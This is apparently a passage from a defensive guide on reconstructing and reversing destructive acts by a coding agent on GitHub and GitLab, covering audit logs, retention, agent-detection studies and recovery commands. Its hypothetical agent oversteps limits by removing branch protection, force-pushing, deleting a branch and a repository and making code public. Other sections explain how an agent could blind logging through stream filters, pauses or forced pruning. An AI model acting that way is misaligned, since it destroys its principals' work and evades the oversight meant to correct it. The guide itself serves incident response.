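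In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) found explicit signs of an agent, such as a trailer or a link to a session, in 334 (5.0%) of the 6,618 pull requests in AIDev's human sample. AIDev had counted these as human because they came from people's accounts. The true share is probably higher, since this check can't find agents that left no sign.

#### Commits and pull requests

A rule for pull requests misses agents that push directly to a branch. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) instead searched commit authors and co-authors for agents' names and found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories. The search matched parts of names, including "claude", so it could have counted commits by a developer named Claude.

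*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared several methods of detecting agents across more than 180 million repositories. It found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to October 2025. A search for the agent's own account as the author returned only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The others came from people's accounts and had a trailer or a similar line in the commit message. An owner who searches an audit log only for agents' accounts risks a similar undercount.

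The two researchers also compared the commits they studied with AIDev's pull requests. Codex had the most pull requests of any agent but appeared in almost none of the commits, and Claude Code showed the opposite pattern. Counting only pull requests missed 79% of the projects where Claude Code appeared in commits. Some agents left almost no trace in either commits or pull requests. Their configuration files show that a project has set up an agent, but not that the agent made a particular change.

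#### Detecting agents without labels

Agents' writing style may identify their pull requests even without labels. Ghaleb trained a classifier on pull requests after removing agents' names, links and trailers. In a balanced test, it separated agents from humans with an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines the share of flagged pull requests that came from agents with the share of agents' pull requests that the classifier flagged. The classifier relied mostly on how agents describe their changes and little on the code.

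Real repositories don't have equal numbers of agent and human commits, which makes telling them apart much harder. Horikawa and colleagues collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 repositories, masked the labels and tested several detectors on repositories not used for training. Agents had written about 6% of the commits in the test. The best detector ranked a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time, but only 33.2% of the commits it flagged as an agent's were correctly identified.

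The researchers had labeled about two of every three flagged commits as human. Some of those labels may be wrong, because they counted a commit as human if it had no recognized sign of an agent and didn't come from a known bot. Even so, a detector of this quality can help someone decide which commits to review first, but it can't establish whether an agent wrote commit B.

It could not help with act (c) or the changed settings, because they produced no text to analyze. These studies measure code that agents contributed and don't estimate how often agents delete branches, overwrite history or loosen permissions.

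### Joining a session to its log entries

A session log can show what an agent tried to do, and the platform's records can show what changed. Reviewers can match the two to identify which changes the agent made and find any that someone else made.

#### A hosted agent

For Copilot cloud agent, the colleagues could proceed as follows:

1. Open one of the agent's commits and follow the `Agent-Logs-Url` link to the session log. If the session produced no commit, they can start with the next step.
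2. Ask an enterprise owner to search for `actor:Copilot` with the repository and date, export the results and group them by `agent_session_id`. The link in the commit may contain the same ID, but GitHub doesn't document its format.
3. Match each entry in the group with a step in the session log, and check that `user` is the person who assigned the task.
4. Look up the agent's branch in the activity view and compare its commit IDs with those in the pull request.
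5. If the enterprise streams session data, find the records for the same user and period. The documented fields have no session ID, so this match depends on the time and on the text of the prompts and tool calls. `github_request_id` identifies a request to Copilot, which is not the request that changed the repository.

On GitLab, the session list is the best starting point if storage was on. If it was off, the colleagues can take the session number from `duo_session_created` and the times from the session's start and end events, then filter the project's audit events for that period by `human_author_id`. If Dana ran two sessions at once with the same service account, these fields wouldn't separate them, because GitLab documents no session ID for ordinary composite-identity events.

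GitLab recommends two further records. The job logs for a session show the commands the agent ran, including any `git push`. `api_request_access_with_scope` events contain the method and path of its REST API requests, but they don't cover GraphQL requests or Git operations. These events are recorded for the whole installation, so someone who can open only the group's events won't find them. The service account's membership of a project shows that the account had access, but not whether it used that access.

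#### Dana's local agent

For the local agent, the token's hash takes the place of the session ID. Someone should first copy the session file and the terminal history from Dana's machine, and calculate the hash before deleting the token. GitHub gives this command for macOS and Linux:

```
echo -n TOKEN | openssl dgst -sha256 -binary | base64
```

An owner can then search the audit log for `hashed_token:"HASH"`, with quotation marks around the hash. The command prints an equals sign at the end of the hash that GitHub's sample lacks, which could make the search fail, so an owner can try the hash with and without it. The search may also fail with a hash from GitHub's script for Windows PowerShell, which prints it in hexadecimal, unlike the sample.

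The search should return acts (a), (d) and (e), which went through the API. For the two pushes, the colleagues can use the activity view. If the session file contains commands and times, the match might look like this:

| Session file, in UTC | Command | Platform record | What connects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | API request to remove the protection on `main` | `protected_branch.destroy`, 14:02:11 | Token hash, branch and time |
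| 14:03:00 | `git push --force origin main` | Force push in the activity view, 14:03:02 | Branch and both commit IDs |
| 14:06:39 | `git push origin --delete release-2` | Branch deletion in the activity view, 14:06:40 | Branch and time |
| 14:09:29 | API request to make `app` public | `repo.access`, 14:09:30 | Token hash, new visibility and time |
| 14:12:04 | API request to delete `old-tools` | `repo.destroy`, 14:12:05 | Token hash, repository and time |

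The force push is the strongest match to the session file because commit IDs are practically unique, and `git push` normally prints enough of each ID to compare. The deletion is a weaker match because Git prints only the branch's name. If the session file uses local time or the machine's clock is wrong, the force push can also be used to work out how far to shift the other times.

GitHub's API responses include a request ID in a header. If the agent's log kept the headers, investigators could compare that ID with `request_id` in the audit log. GitHub doesn't document that the two are the same, but a match would connect a command to its audit log entry without comparing timestamps.

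The colleagues should then look at the entries and commands that remain unmatched. If an entry from Dana's account has no matching command in the session file, Dana, another program or an intruder may have made the change, or part of the session file may be missing. A command with no matching entry may have failed, as the agent's first force push did, or it may have changed something that GitHub doesn't log.

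## Who can read the records, and for how long

The colleagues can match a session to the platform's records only while those records exist and someone on the team can open them. These are the main rules as of October 2026:

| Record | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub activity view | Anyone with read access to the repository | No stated limit |
| GitHub events feed | Anyone who can read the repository's metadata | 30 days, up to 300 events |
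| GitHub security log | The owner of the personal account | 90 days |
| GitHub organization log | Organization owners | 180 days |
| GitHub enterprise log | Enterprise owners | 180 days |
| GitHub Git events | Organization and enterprise owners on Enterprise Cloud | 7 days |
| GitHub API request events | Anyone with access to the enterprise's own store | As long as the enterprise keeps them |
| GitHub workflow runs and logs | Anyone with read access to the repository | 90 days by default |
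| GitLab activity feed | People with access to the project, on any plan | 3 years |
| GitLab saved audit events | Mainly project maintainers and group owners, on Premium or Ultimate | Indefinitely |
| GitLab streamed events | Anyone with access to the customer's own store, on Ultimate | As long as the customer keeps them |

### GitHub's limits

An enterprise's log also keeps most entries for 180 days and Git events for seven, according to GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*. GitHub's figures are not entirely consistent. Its guide to the organization log also mentions "up to seven months", and *Access, capture, and consume your audit logs* gives six months. A request through the GraphQL API may return only 90 to 120 days of entries, so an owner looking for an entry from five months ago may need the website or the REST API.

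In January 2024, GitHub's public roadmap included a plan to widen access to historical logs (item 921). GitHub's current documentation still lists the limits above, so an owner may not be able to get older entries.

A personal account's log covers a shorter period. GitHub's *セキュリティ ログをレビューする*, the Japanese edition of its security log guide, gives a limit of 90 days.

GitHub's *Audit Log Git events and REST API are generally available* (2021) announced Git events for Enterprise Cloud customers. Free and Team customers still can't view Git events or any API activity. An organization that doesn't belong to an enterprise can't stream its log on any plan. Its owners can download entries through the REST API, including the last seven days of Git events, if it pays for Enterprise Cloud. On the other plans, they have to export the log by hand.

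Exports and API responses omit Git events initiated in a browser or through GitHub's APIs, according to GitHub's *Exporting audit log activity for your enterprise*. If Dana's agent had overwritten `main` through the API, an owner would find no `git.push` entry in an export, even on the same day. The spare-repository test described earlier is therefore useful only for checking whether a stream includes such events.

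Agents that run inside workflows also leave a record in the workflow runs. GitHub kept these runs for more than 400 days until October 2026, but they now expire with their logs, after 90 days by default (GitHub, *Actions retention will cover checks, workflow runs, and statuses*, 2026). The owner of a private repository can extend this to 400 days, but the maximum for a public repository is 90 days.

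Customers who run GitHub Enterprise Server choose the retention period, and the server permanently deletes older entries. According to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*, the option to enable Git events doesn't appear when the period is "infinite", so an owner who wants those events must choose a finite one.

### GitLab's limits

GitLab keeps saved audit events indefinitely. The rule covers GitLab.com, self-managed installations and GitLab Dedicated, which GitLab runs for individual customers.

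GitLab.com used to have a stricter rule, under which events could be deleted after 400 days or when a customer moved to a plan without audit events. Jang removed that passage from the documentation in *Remove AuditEvent retention policy from documentation*. Customers who downgrade still lose access to the audit event pages, so it is sensible to export the events first. Upgrading after an incident may not help, because GitLab doesn't specify whether it saves events for projects on the Free plan that their owners could open later.

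More people can read GitLab's records than GitHub's. On GitLab, a colleague with the Maintainer role in `app` could look up who removed the protection on `main`, while on GitHub only an organization owner could do so. Only an owner of `example-group` could see everyone's events for the group, including the deletion of `old-tools`. Someone with the Developer role can see only events for their own actions.

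GitLab limits each query to 30 days, so searching 200 days takes seven queries. The website displays times in the reader's time zone, while CSV exports use UTC, so colleagues in different time zones can compare exports more easily than screenshots.

### Streaming

Streaming copies new entries to a store that the customer runs and can keep them in for as long as it chooses. On GitHub, an enterprise owner can stream entries to services such as Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage, Datadog or Splunk. The stream covers ordinary entries and Git events from every organization in the enterprise.

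An audit log stream contains only activity from the moment someone enables it, according to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*. If `example-org` belonged to an enterprise that set up a stream the morning after the agent's work, the stream would contain none of the five acts. The owner could still export the existing log that day, along with the last seven days of Git events, and keep both files with the streamed data.

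Two useful kinds of data are off by default:

- **API requests.** Even after an enterprise owner turns these on, GitHub streams only requests to what it calls security-relevant endpoints, so an owner should test whether that includes the requests that move and delete refs.
- **IP addresses.** An enterprise on Enterprise Cloud can choose to display them. Unless the enterprise manages its members' accounts, GitHub displays an address only for actions on the enterprise itself or on its private and internal repositories. Later actions in `app` might therefore have no address, because the agent had made it public.

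GitHub recommends setting up the stream and enabling both options before any incident occurs.

A stream can also lose entries. If an owner pauses the stream, GitHub holds entries for seven days and sends them when the stream resumes, so a ten-day pause would lose the first three days. After a pause of three weeks or more, the stream starts again from the present and delivers nothing from the gap. Datadog accepts entries no more than 18 hours old, so even a weekend's pause risks losing entries. GitHub checks each stream every 24 hours. If the setup is wrong, it emails the enterprise's owners, who have six days to fix it before entries may be lost.

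A smaller problem is that entries can arrive late. GitHub (2026) reported that its audit log service lost its connection to its database for 28 minutes on 1 April 2026. New entries arrived up to 29 minutes late, but none were lost. An owner who can't find an entry within minutes of an incident should check again later before concluding that it doesn't exist.

On GitLab's Ultimate plan, the owner of a top-level group can send audit events to any service that accepts JSON over HTTP, or to Google Cloud Logging or Amazon S3, according to GitLab's *Audit event streaming for top-level groups*. Each event sent to an HTTP destination includes a verification token that helps the receiving server reject forged events. Both GitHub and GitLab may deliver an event twice, so a script that counts pushes has to remove duplicates first.

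The store also protects the evidence from the agent. GitHub's sample policy for Amazon S3 lets GitHub write files but not read or delete them. An agent with Dana's GitHub credentials couldn't delete anything from the store unless it also found a credential for the store on Dana's machine.

Customers in regulated industries may have to keep logs for longer. JoeNunnelley, in *What are our options if we are required to retain*, asked how other GitHub customers keep their logs for a year or more. The only reply recommended streaming, which doesn't help an organization outside an enterprise.

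### Changes to the logging setup

An agent with enough rights could also change what the platform records, so changes to the logging setup need records of their own. GitLab saves audit events for these changes to a top-level group's streams:

| Change | Saved event types |
|---|---|
| Someone adds, edits or deletes a destination | `created_group_audit_event_streaming_destination`, `updated_group_audit_event_streaming_destination`, `deleted_group_audit_event_streaming_destination` |
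| Someone adds or removes a filter by event type | `event_type_filters_created`, `event_type_filters_deleted` |
| Someone adds or removes a filter by group or project | `created_group_namespace_filter`, `deleted_group_namespace_filter` |

Because GitLab saves these events in its own database, a group owner can still find them after the stream has stopped. Filters deserve as much attention as deletions, because a destination without filters receives every event, but an agent could add a filter for one harmless type and cut off the rest while the stream still appeared to work. An owner can also deactivate a destination without deleting it. This stops streaming to it immediately, and GitLab describes no buffer like GitHub's.

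On GitHub, software can change the streaming setup too. GitHub's *Programmatic audit log configuration and multi endpoint streaming* (2024) announced a private beta for configuring streams through the REST API and a preview of streaming to two places at once. Dana's agent couldn't have changed a stream, because that requires an enterprise owner's rights. An enterprise owner can find out what GitHub logs about such a change by adding a second stream, deleting it and searching the enterprise log for that day. An alarm in the receiving system that goes off when no events arrive for a long time would also catch a paused stream. The threshold should be well above 29 minutes, given the delay in April.

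An agent could delete the record of its own workflow run through the REST API, but the audit log would then contain a `workflows.delete_workflow_run` entry.

Shortening the retention period can also destroy old evidence without anyone deleting a particular entry. GitLab's *Audit Event data retention settings* proposes letting administrators choose a period in whole years. It requires every change to the setting to create an audit event, starting with the first release, so that people can detect misuse. It also raises the possibility of delaying the deletion in case someone changes the setting by accident.

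### Finding out on day 3, day 10 or day 200

Dana's agent did its work on 5 October 2026. The table shows which acts the colleagues could still date and attribute to Dana's account on GitHub if they noticed on day 3 (8 October), day 10 (15 October) or day 200 (23 April 2027). It assumes that `app` still exists, that an ordinary branch protection rule covered `main`, and that any stream was running before the agent started.

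| Discovery | Free personal account | Standalone organization | Enterprise without streaming | Enterprise with streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | (b), (c), (d), (e) | All five; Git events too on Enterprise Cloud | All five, plus Git events | All five, plus Git events |
| Day 10 | (b), (c), (d), (e) | All five | All five | All five, plus Git events |
| Day 200 | (b), (c) | (b), (c) | (b), (c) | All five, plus Git events |

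The force push and the branch deletion remain in every cell because the activity view records them, assuming it still reaches back 200 days. The other three acts, (a), (d) and (e), depend on the audit log. On a personal account, (a) probably leaves no entry, and only Dana could look up (d) and (e). In an organization, the entries for all three expire in early April, about three weeks before day 200.

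Between day 3 and day 10, the colleagues lose the Git events, along with their evidence about SSH keys and recent clones.

The loss would be greater if the agent had also force-pushed a branch in `old-tools` before deleting the repository, because the colleagues can't open its activity view. On day 3, an enterprise owner could still find the `git.push` entry. By day 10, only an enterprise that streams its audit log would have that entry.

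A free organization counts as a standalone organization in the table. Moving a repository from a personal account to a free organization therefore doubles how long its log entries are kept, adds entries for branch protection, and lets a second owner read them all.

On GitLab, the day of discovery doesn't affect which acts the colleagues can date. Even on day 200 and without a stream, they could date (b) and (c) on the Free plan and all five acts on Premium.

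### Volume, cost and small teams

GitHub's explanations for its limits mostly concern the burden of storing and searching large amounts of data. It keeps Git events off the audit log's web page because there are so many, and it advises Enterprise Server customers to monitor their storage if they enable these events. GitHub cut the events feed from 90 days to 30 in January 2025, and its *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API, Atom feed, /timeline* (2024) gives the need to keep scaling as the reason. GitHub cited speed and reliability as its reasons for keeping workflow runs for a shorter time.

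Clones and pushes produce so many events that it makes sense to keep them for a shorter time than changes to settings. Volume is a weaker reason to reserve records for paying customers. A three-person team produces few Git events, although GitHub would have to store them for a great many small teams. Changes to settings are much rarer than pushes, and GitLab keeps records of them indefinitely for Premium customers, so storage alone is unlikely to explain why Free customers can't see them.

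The argument for wider access is that small teams run coding agents too. An agent with admin rights can delete a repository as easily on a free plan as in a large enterprise, and a small team is less likely to have a security specialist who prepared for it. On GitHub, this argument has limited force for the five acts, because a free organization can date and attribute as many of them as an enterprise that doesn't stream its log. However, the free organization lacks the supporting evidence in Git events and an automatic way to save its log. The argument is stronger on GitLab, where only paying customers can date all five acts.

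A more expensive GitHub plan doesn't solve every access problem. In a GitHub discussion, one user asked for an audit log for each repository, so that the team responsible for the repository could see changes to branch protection without an organization owner's rights. Dana's colleagues would have needed such a log for act (a).

Small teams can fill some of the gaps. On GitHub, an organization owner can export the log every few months, before the 180 days run out, and a script can save each repository's activity list daily. A team on GitLab Free can use a script to save its projects' settings daily. Comparing two consecutive copies would show a setting's old value and narrow the change to a one-day window, but it wouldn't identify the account that made the change.

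## What can be restored, and until when

The colleagues can undo most of what the agent did, but some of the content may disappear long before the audit records that show it was lost. On GitLab.com, for example, the colleagues have only 30 days to restore `old-tools`, while the audit events for its deletion are kept indefinitely.

### Why old commits survive

A force push or a branch deletion changes only a ref, so the old commits stay on the server as unreachable objects, which no ref leads to. `git gc` deletes these objects only after a grace period, two weeks by default. Until then, someone who knows a commit's ID can usually retrieve it.

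GitLab also uses a grace period of two weeks in its scheduled housekeeping. If someone starts the removal of unreachable objects by hand, the grace period drops to 30 minutes. GitLab's *Projects API* includes a request that does this:

```
POST /projects/:id/housekeeping?task=prune
```

An agent told to tidy up might well send this request to shrink the repository. If no one sends it, the two weeks for acts (b) and (c) would end on 19 October 2026. The colleagues may have less time than that, because Git's own clean-up is based on the age of the stored object, not on how long it has been unreachable, and GitLab doesn't specify which it uses.

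Many commits on GitLab last longer than two weeks because GitLab creates hidden refs to them. An older edition of GitLab's *Reduce repository size* lists hidden refs for merge requests, pipelines (automated builds and tests) and environments, as well as "keep-around" refs, which exist only to preserve a commit. Users can't remove keep-around refs, and in busy repositories they accumulate and slow Git down, so GitLab's *Stop creating keep-around refs* proposes working out which ones are necessary. If GitLab creates fewer of them, more commits will disappear after two weeks.

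### How long GitHub keeps unreachable commits

GitHub doesn't appear to publish a comparable period. The best evidence comes from searches for leaked passwords and keys, since developers often force-push to hide a secret they committed by mistake. The security company Neodyme reported that GitHub doesn't delete force-pushed commits, although a normal clone leaves them out.

In 2025, a security researcher tested this on a large scale. Brizinov, in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, used GH Archive, a project that saves GitHub's public event stream. The scan had four steps:

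1. Select the push events since 2020 that contained no new commits. Such an event usually means that a developer moved a branch back to an earlier commit.
2. Take the `before` commit ID from each event.
3. Fetch that commit from GitHub.
4. Search the commit and its ancestors for secrets with TruffleHog, a program made by Truffle Security.

Brizinov found thousands of secrets that still worked and earned about $25,000 in rewards for reporting them. One was a GitHub token with admin rights over every repository of Istio, a widely used open-source networking project. The Istio team quickly revoked it. The most useful result for recovery is that GitHub still had one commit ten years after a force push removed it from its branch in 2015.

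Truffle Security also published an estimate of how many such commits exist, in Leon's *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*. Leon counted 15 million pushes in the archive that had no new commits. In a sample of 1,500 repositories, these pushes led to an average of 3.68 commits per push that were no longer on any branch. If the sample is representative, the total is about 55 million commits. Leon mentions hundreds of live secrets where Brizinov reports thousands, but this difference doesn't affect the evidence that commits survive.

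Neither post reports what share of the commits GitHub had already removed, so the colleagues can't tell from the scan how likely commit A is to survive. Some fetches failed, and Leon suggests that either routine clean-up or GitHub Support, acting on a request, had removed those commits.

The scan also covered only public repositories and pushes without new commits. It would have skipped act (b), which uploaded commit B, and act (c), which deleted a branch. GitHub has no obvious reason to treat those commits differently, but the evidence for them is indirect. The scan does show that a force push that sends no new commits can produce a `PushEvent` in the events feed, since the archive contains millions of such events.

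There is less evidence about GitLab. Truffle Security scanned all of GitLab and Bitbucket, another hosting platform, in fall 2025 and found 22,000 live secrets (*Leaked and Still Live*). The study traced secrets through Git history to see how developers dealt with them, not to find out how long GitLab keeps unreachable commits.

### Rebuilding a branch

The colleagues start with the old commit IDs, which they can get from GitHub's activity view or GitLab's activity feed. They should first create a branch at each old commit, because this makes the commit reachable again and protects it from clean-up. On GitHub, this takes two API requests:

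```
gh api repos/example-org/app/git/refs \
  -f ref=refs/heads/rescue-main \
  -f sha=ID-OF-COMMIT-A

gh api repos/example-org/app/git/refs \
  -f ref=refs/heads/release-2 \
  -f sha=LAST-COMMIT-OF-RELEASE-2
```

The second request completes the repair of act (c). Each commit contains its parent's ID, so restoring the last commit brings back the whole branch. GitLab's request for creating a branch also accepts a commit ID:

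```
glab api --method POST "projects/example-group%2Fapp/repository/branches?branch=release-2&ref=LAST-COMMIT-OF-RELEASE-2"
```

Repairing `main` is harder if people have already built on commit B. If nobody has, the colleagues can move the branch back to A:

```
git fetch origin
git push --force-with-lease=main:ID-OF-COMMIT-B \
  origin origin/rescue-main:main
```

The `--force-with-lease` option makes the push fail if `main` no longer points to B, so the colleagues can't accidentally overwrite someone else's new work. They should run this command before they restore the protection on `main`, which would otherwise block their force push as it blocked the agent's first one. Anyone who has already fetched B should then reset their own copy of `main`, or they could merge B's history back in.

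If someone has pushed new work on top of B, it is safer to leave `main` where it is and copy the missing bug fix onto it with `git cherry-pick`. The older commits would remain combined into one, but the code would be complete again. The colleagues can keep `rescue-main` as a record of the original history.

#### Restoring from a pull request

GitHub shows a button on a pull request's page for restoring its deleted branch. The unofficial guide *Recover branch* explains how to use the button when the branch was merged and then deleted through the pull request. The button should also appear if the pull request was closed without merging.

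In the example, `release-2` may never have had a pull request. If it did, the colleagues can also fetch the commits from the hidden ref that GitHub keeps for each pull request. For pull request 12, the command is:

```
git fetch origin pull/12/head:release-2
```

This creates the branch in the colleague's clone, and an ordinary push then puts it back on GitHub. The colleagues don't need the old commit ID for either method.

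#### Restoring from a clone

If the server no longer has the commits, a colleague's clone may. A clone that fetched `release-2` before the deletion normally still has a ref called `origin/release-2`, and its owner can push the branch back:

```
git push origin origin/release-2:refs/heads/release-2
```

The owner should avoid `git fetch --prune` until then, because that command removes refs to branches that the server no longer has.

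To find commit A, a colleague can run `git reflog show origin/main`, which lists the commits that `origin/main` has pointed to in their clone. By default, Git can drop the entry for an overwritten commit after 30 days. If the entry is gone, `git fsck --lost-found` may still find the commit. Dana's machine is a good place to look because the agent worked there, but colleagues can't download reflogs from GitHub.

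#### Searching without a commit ID

Without a clone or a commit ID, the colleagues could still try guessing the ID on GitHub. Brizinov notes that the first four characters can be enough to open a commit. TruffleHog has an experimental mode that tries all 65,536 combinations of four hexadecimal characters, which takes a day or two for one repository. In a large repository, several commits may begin with the same four characters, so four may not be enough to identify one.

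### Deleted repositories on GitHub

For act (e), GitHub allows 90 days, so the last day to restore `old-tools` is 3 January 2027. An owner of `example-org` can restore it in the organization's settings, under "Deleted repositories". Dana can't, although Dana's admin rights over the repository were enough to delete it. If the repository had belonged to Dana's personal account, only Dana could have restored it. A deleted repository can take up to an hour to appear under "Deleted repositories".

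GitHub won't restore a repository this way while other repositories remain in its fork network (the original repository, its forks and their forks). The owner would first have to delete or detach all the others, or ask GitHub Support for help. According to one version of GitHub's instructions, only customers on a paid plan can ask Support to do this.

This exception is unlikely to affect `old-tools`, because deleting a private repository also deletes its forks. It would matter if `old-tools` were itself a fork of a repository that still exists. GitHub doesn't explain whether restoring a private repository also restores the forks deleted with it.

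GitHub restores a repository without its team permissions. Until an owner grants them again, people who had access only through a team may be unable to open the repository. The owner should also check the other settings, since GitHub's list of what it doesn't restore may be incomplete.

On GitHub Enterprise Server, only an enterprise owner can restore a deleted repository. GitHub says the server usually keeps it for 90 days and then erases it, unless a legal hold applies. If the repository belonged to a fork network, it comes back separated from that network. The restored copy has no team permissions or release attachments, so a company that distributes software through releases will need its own copies of those files.

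After the 90 days, the colleagues can push a clone to a new repository, but this restores only the Git data in that clone.

### Deleted projects on GitLab

GitLab has changed its rules for deleted projects several times since 2023. A project now normally waits in a pending state before GitLab deletes it. According to a copy of GitLab's *Manage projects*, paying customers got this delay by default in version 16.0, and the Free plan and personal projects got it in version 18.0. GitLab extended the delay on GitLab.com from 7 days to 30 on 10 July 2025 (GitLab, 2025).

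| Offering | Time to restore | Immediate deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab.com, every plan | 30 days | Not available; the customer can open a support ticket |
| GitLab Dedicated | 30 days by default; administrators can choose 1 to 90 | Not available |
| Self-managed | 30 days by default; administrators can choose 1 to 90 | Possible if the installation allows it |

GitLab's *Control access and visibility* gives a range of 1 to 90 days for the retention period after deletion. A self-managed installation may have a period much shorter than 30 days because an administrator chose one or because it runs an older version. The default used to be seven days, and GitLab's *Disallow immediate deletion behind :disallow_immediate_deletion FF* changed the documented default to 30 days in version 18.4.

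On GitLab.com, the colleagues have until 4 November 2026 to restore `old-tools`. Someone with the Owner role can select "Restore project" in the project's general settings or use this API request:

```
POST /projects/:id/restore
```

If a GitLab project is restored while it is pending deletion, its issues and merge requests should still be there, because GitLab doesn't delete the project's data during that period. Scheduled pipelines stop running while deletion is pending. GitLab doesn't explain whether they resume after a restore, so whoever restores the project should check any that publish software or make backups.

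A deleted GitLab project may be hard to find under its old name. In July 2025, GitLab was planning to rename a deleted project's path automatically so that people could reuse the original path immediately. The list of inactive projects shows which ones are pending deletion, with a restore option next to each.

Whether GitLab deletes the project can also depend on Dana's access. If Dana loses access before the 30 days are over, GitLab restores the project instead of permanently deleting it, unless Dana has regained the Owner role by the time the deletion job runs. A company that suspends Dana's access during an investigation might therefore save `old-tools` by accident, but restoring it by hand is much safer.

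#### Immediate deletion

On a self-managed installation that allows it, an agent can skip the waiting period with two API requests. The first marks the project for deletion, and the second removes it:

```
DELETE /projects/31

DELETE /projects/31?permanently_remove=true&full_path=PATH-OF-THE-PROJECT
```

The second request needs the project's full path as well as its ID. This requirement protects against some mistakes, but an agent can look up the path with another request. The website's equivalent of the second request is the "Delete immediately" button, which appears after someone schedules the deletion.

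GitLab's *Rollout of allow_immediate_namespaces_deletion* (2025) scheduled the removal of immediate deletion from GitLab.com for 20 October 2025, and current documentation confirms that it is no longer available there. For other installations, version 18.5 introduced a setting that controls immediate deletion, initially behind a feature flag that was off by default. An administrator should check what their version allows before giving an agent the Owner role. On the Premium and Ultimate plans, they can also restrict project deletion to administrators.

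#### After final deletion

According to GitLab's *Infrastructure Department Frequently Asked Questions*, GitLab can't restore a customer's project after its final deletion. GitLab's *Deleted Project Restoration* describes a laborious procedure its engineers have for GitLab.com, but customers can't count on them to use it. The engineers restore a full backup of the database, use it to locate the project's files, then export the project and import it again. GitLab also runs a copy of the database eight hours behind the live one, and has a special procedure for more recent deletions. Even a successful restoration doesn't bring back container images (packaged copies of software) or files produced by pipelines.

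GitLab tells its support staff to suggest that GitLab Dedicated customers restore a project that is still pending deletion or push a local clone. Administrators of self-managed installations may also be able to restore from their own backups, if they have kept them.

### Changed settings and exposed code

GitHub and GitLab have no general way to undo changes to settings, so someone has to re-enter the old values by hand. GitHub rulesets are an exception, because an administrator can restore an earlier version from the ruleset's history.

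#### Restoring the protection on `main`

If a branch protection rule covered `main`, an admin has to create it again. GitHub's API request might look like this:

```
PUT /repos/example-org/app/branches/main/protection
{
  "required_status_checks": null,
  "enforce_admins": true,
  "required_pull_request_reviews": {
    "required_approving_review_count": 2
  },
  "restrictions": null,
  "allow_force_pushes": false
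}
```

The colleagues know from the rejected push that the old rule restricted force pushes, but the other values in this request are guesses, including the one for status checks (automated tests that must pass before a merge). If the log doesn't contain the old values, the colleagues could ask whoever set up the rule or copy the settings from a similar repository. In the meantime, a temporary rule that blocks force pushes and deletions is better than none.

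The same agent could remove the new rule too. Before adding it, the colleagues should either save the hash of the agent's token for the investigation and then revoke the token, or take away Dana's admin rights over the repository.

#### Making the repository private again

Act (d) is the most urgent to reverse, because strangers can copy the code for as long as the repository remains public. This request makes it private on GitHub:

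```
gh api --method PATCH repos/example-org/app \
  -f visibility=private
```

On GitLab, colleagues who aren't sure whether the project used to be private or internal can choose private first and widen access later.

The request prevents further access through the repository itself but can't remove copies already made. A GitHub fork made while the repository was public stays public. Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported* warns that anyone can still access commits from a deleted or private repository as long as one fork exists.

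The exposed code probably included the commits that the agent had just removed. Commit A and the old `release-2` were no longer on any branch when the repository became public, but they were probably still on the server. Anyone who found or guessed their IDs could have opened them. If a developer had once force-pushed to hide a password in `app`, that password could have been exposed too.

The colleagues should therefore replace every password and key that appears in the repository's current files or history, including any removed commits they can retrieve. They could start with files named `.env`, which often contain a program's passwords and keys and were the most common source of working secrets in Brizinov's scan.

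Developers often don't replace leaked keys. Truffle Security tracked 10,000 secrets that had leaked from public GitHub repositories and found that 74% still worked a month later. When developers did revoke a secret, they almost always did so within three days. More than half the time, when they removed the exposed file, they never replaced the key. Truffle Security sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits from drawing attention to the problem. Regardless of its figures, a copied key works until someone revokes it, even if the repository is private again.

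### Recovery steps and deadlines for the five acts

The dates assume that the agent did its work on 5 October 2026 and that the GitLab projects are on GitLab.com.

| Act | Record needed | Restore step | Deadline on GitHub | Deadline on GitLab.com |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) turns off protection on `main` | Old rule, from the log, ruleset history or a saved copy | Create the rule again, or restore the earlier ruleset version | None for the setting; log entries and ruleset history last 180 days | None |
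| (b) force-pushes `main` | ID of commit A | Create a branch at A, then move `main` back or copy the missing fix | None stated, but GitHub may remove the commit | 19 October 2026 at the latest, unless a hidden ref preserves the commit; as little as 30 minutes after a manual clean-up |
| (c) deletes `release-2` | ID of its last commit, its pull request or a clone | Create the branch again | Same as (b) | Same as (b) |
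| (d) makes the repository public | Old visibility | Change the visibility back and replace exposed keys | None for the setting; nobody can recall copies | None for the setting; nobody can recall copies |
| (e) deletes a second repository | Its name and the date of deletion | An owner restores it; on GitHub, the owner also grants team permissions again | 3 January 2027 | 4 November 2026 |

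## What investigators rebuilt in real incidents

Dana's case is invented, but investigators have relied on the same kinds of records after real incidents. The five below took place in 2025 and 2026, and each involved an AI agent or malware that tried to use one. In three of them, the attackers got in by submitting text or files that a project's automated workflows ran as code.

### A branch pushed to a Datadog repository

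On 27 February 2026, a GitHub account called `hackerbot-claw` opened two pull requests in `datadog-iac-scanner`, a public repository owned by the monitoring company Datadog. The account described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Datadog checks new code with a language model system, which raised an alert about half a minute after the first pull request appeared.

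Datadog's security team then found that the attacker had changed very little, adding one branch, named with a robot and a lobster emoji, and one harmless commit. The commit arrived at 05:46:45 UTC, two minutes after the attacker's command ran in the second pull request's workflow. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper attribute this finding to GitHub's audit logs in *When an AI agent came knocking*, but don't name the log entry. GitHub lists no branch field for `git.push`, so the branch's name may have come from another record, such as the push events that Datadog's checking system continuously collects.

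The team also used Datadog's organization rules to establish what the attacker had not changed. Its rulesets require a pull request for any change to a default branch and restrict who can write to tags. Another setting stops workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The token the attacker used therefore could not have altered `main` or a tag, so the team didn't have to rely on the absence of log entries to show this.

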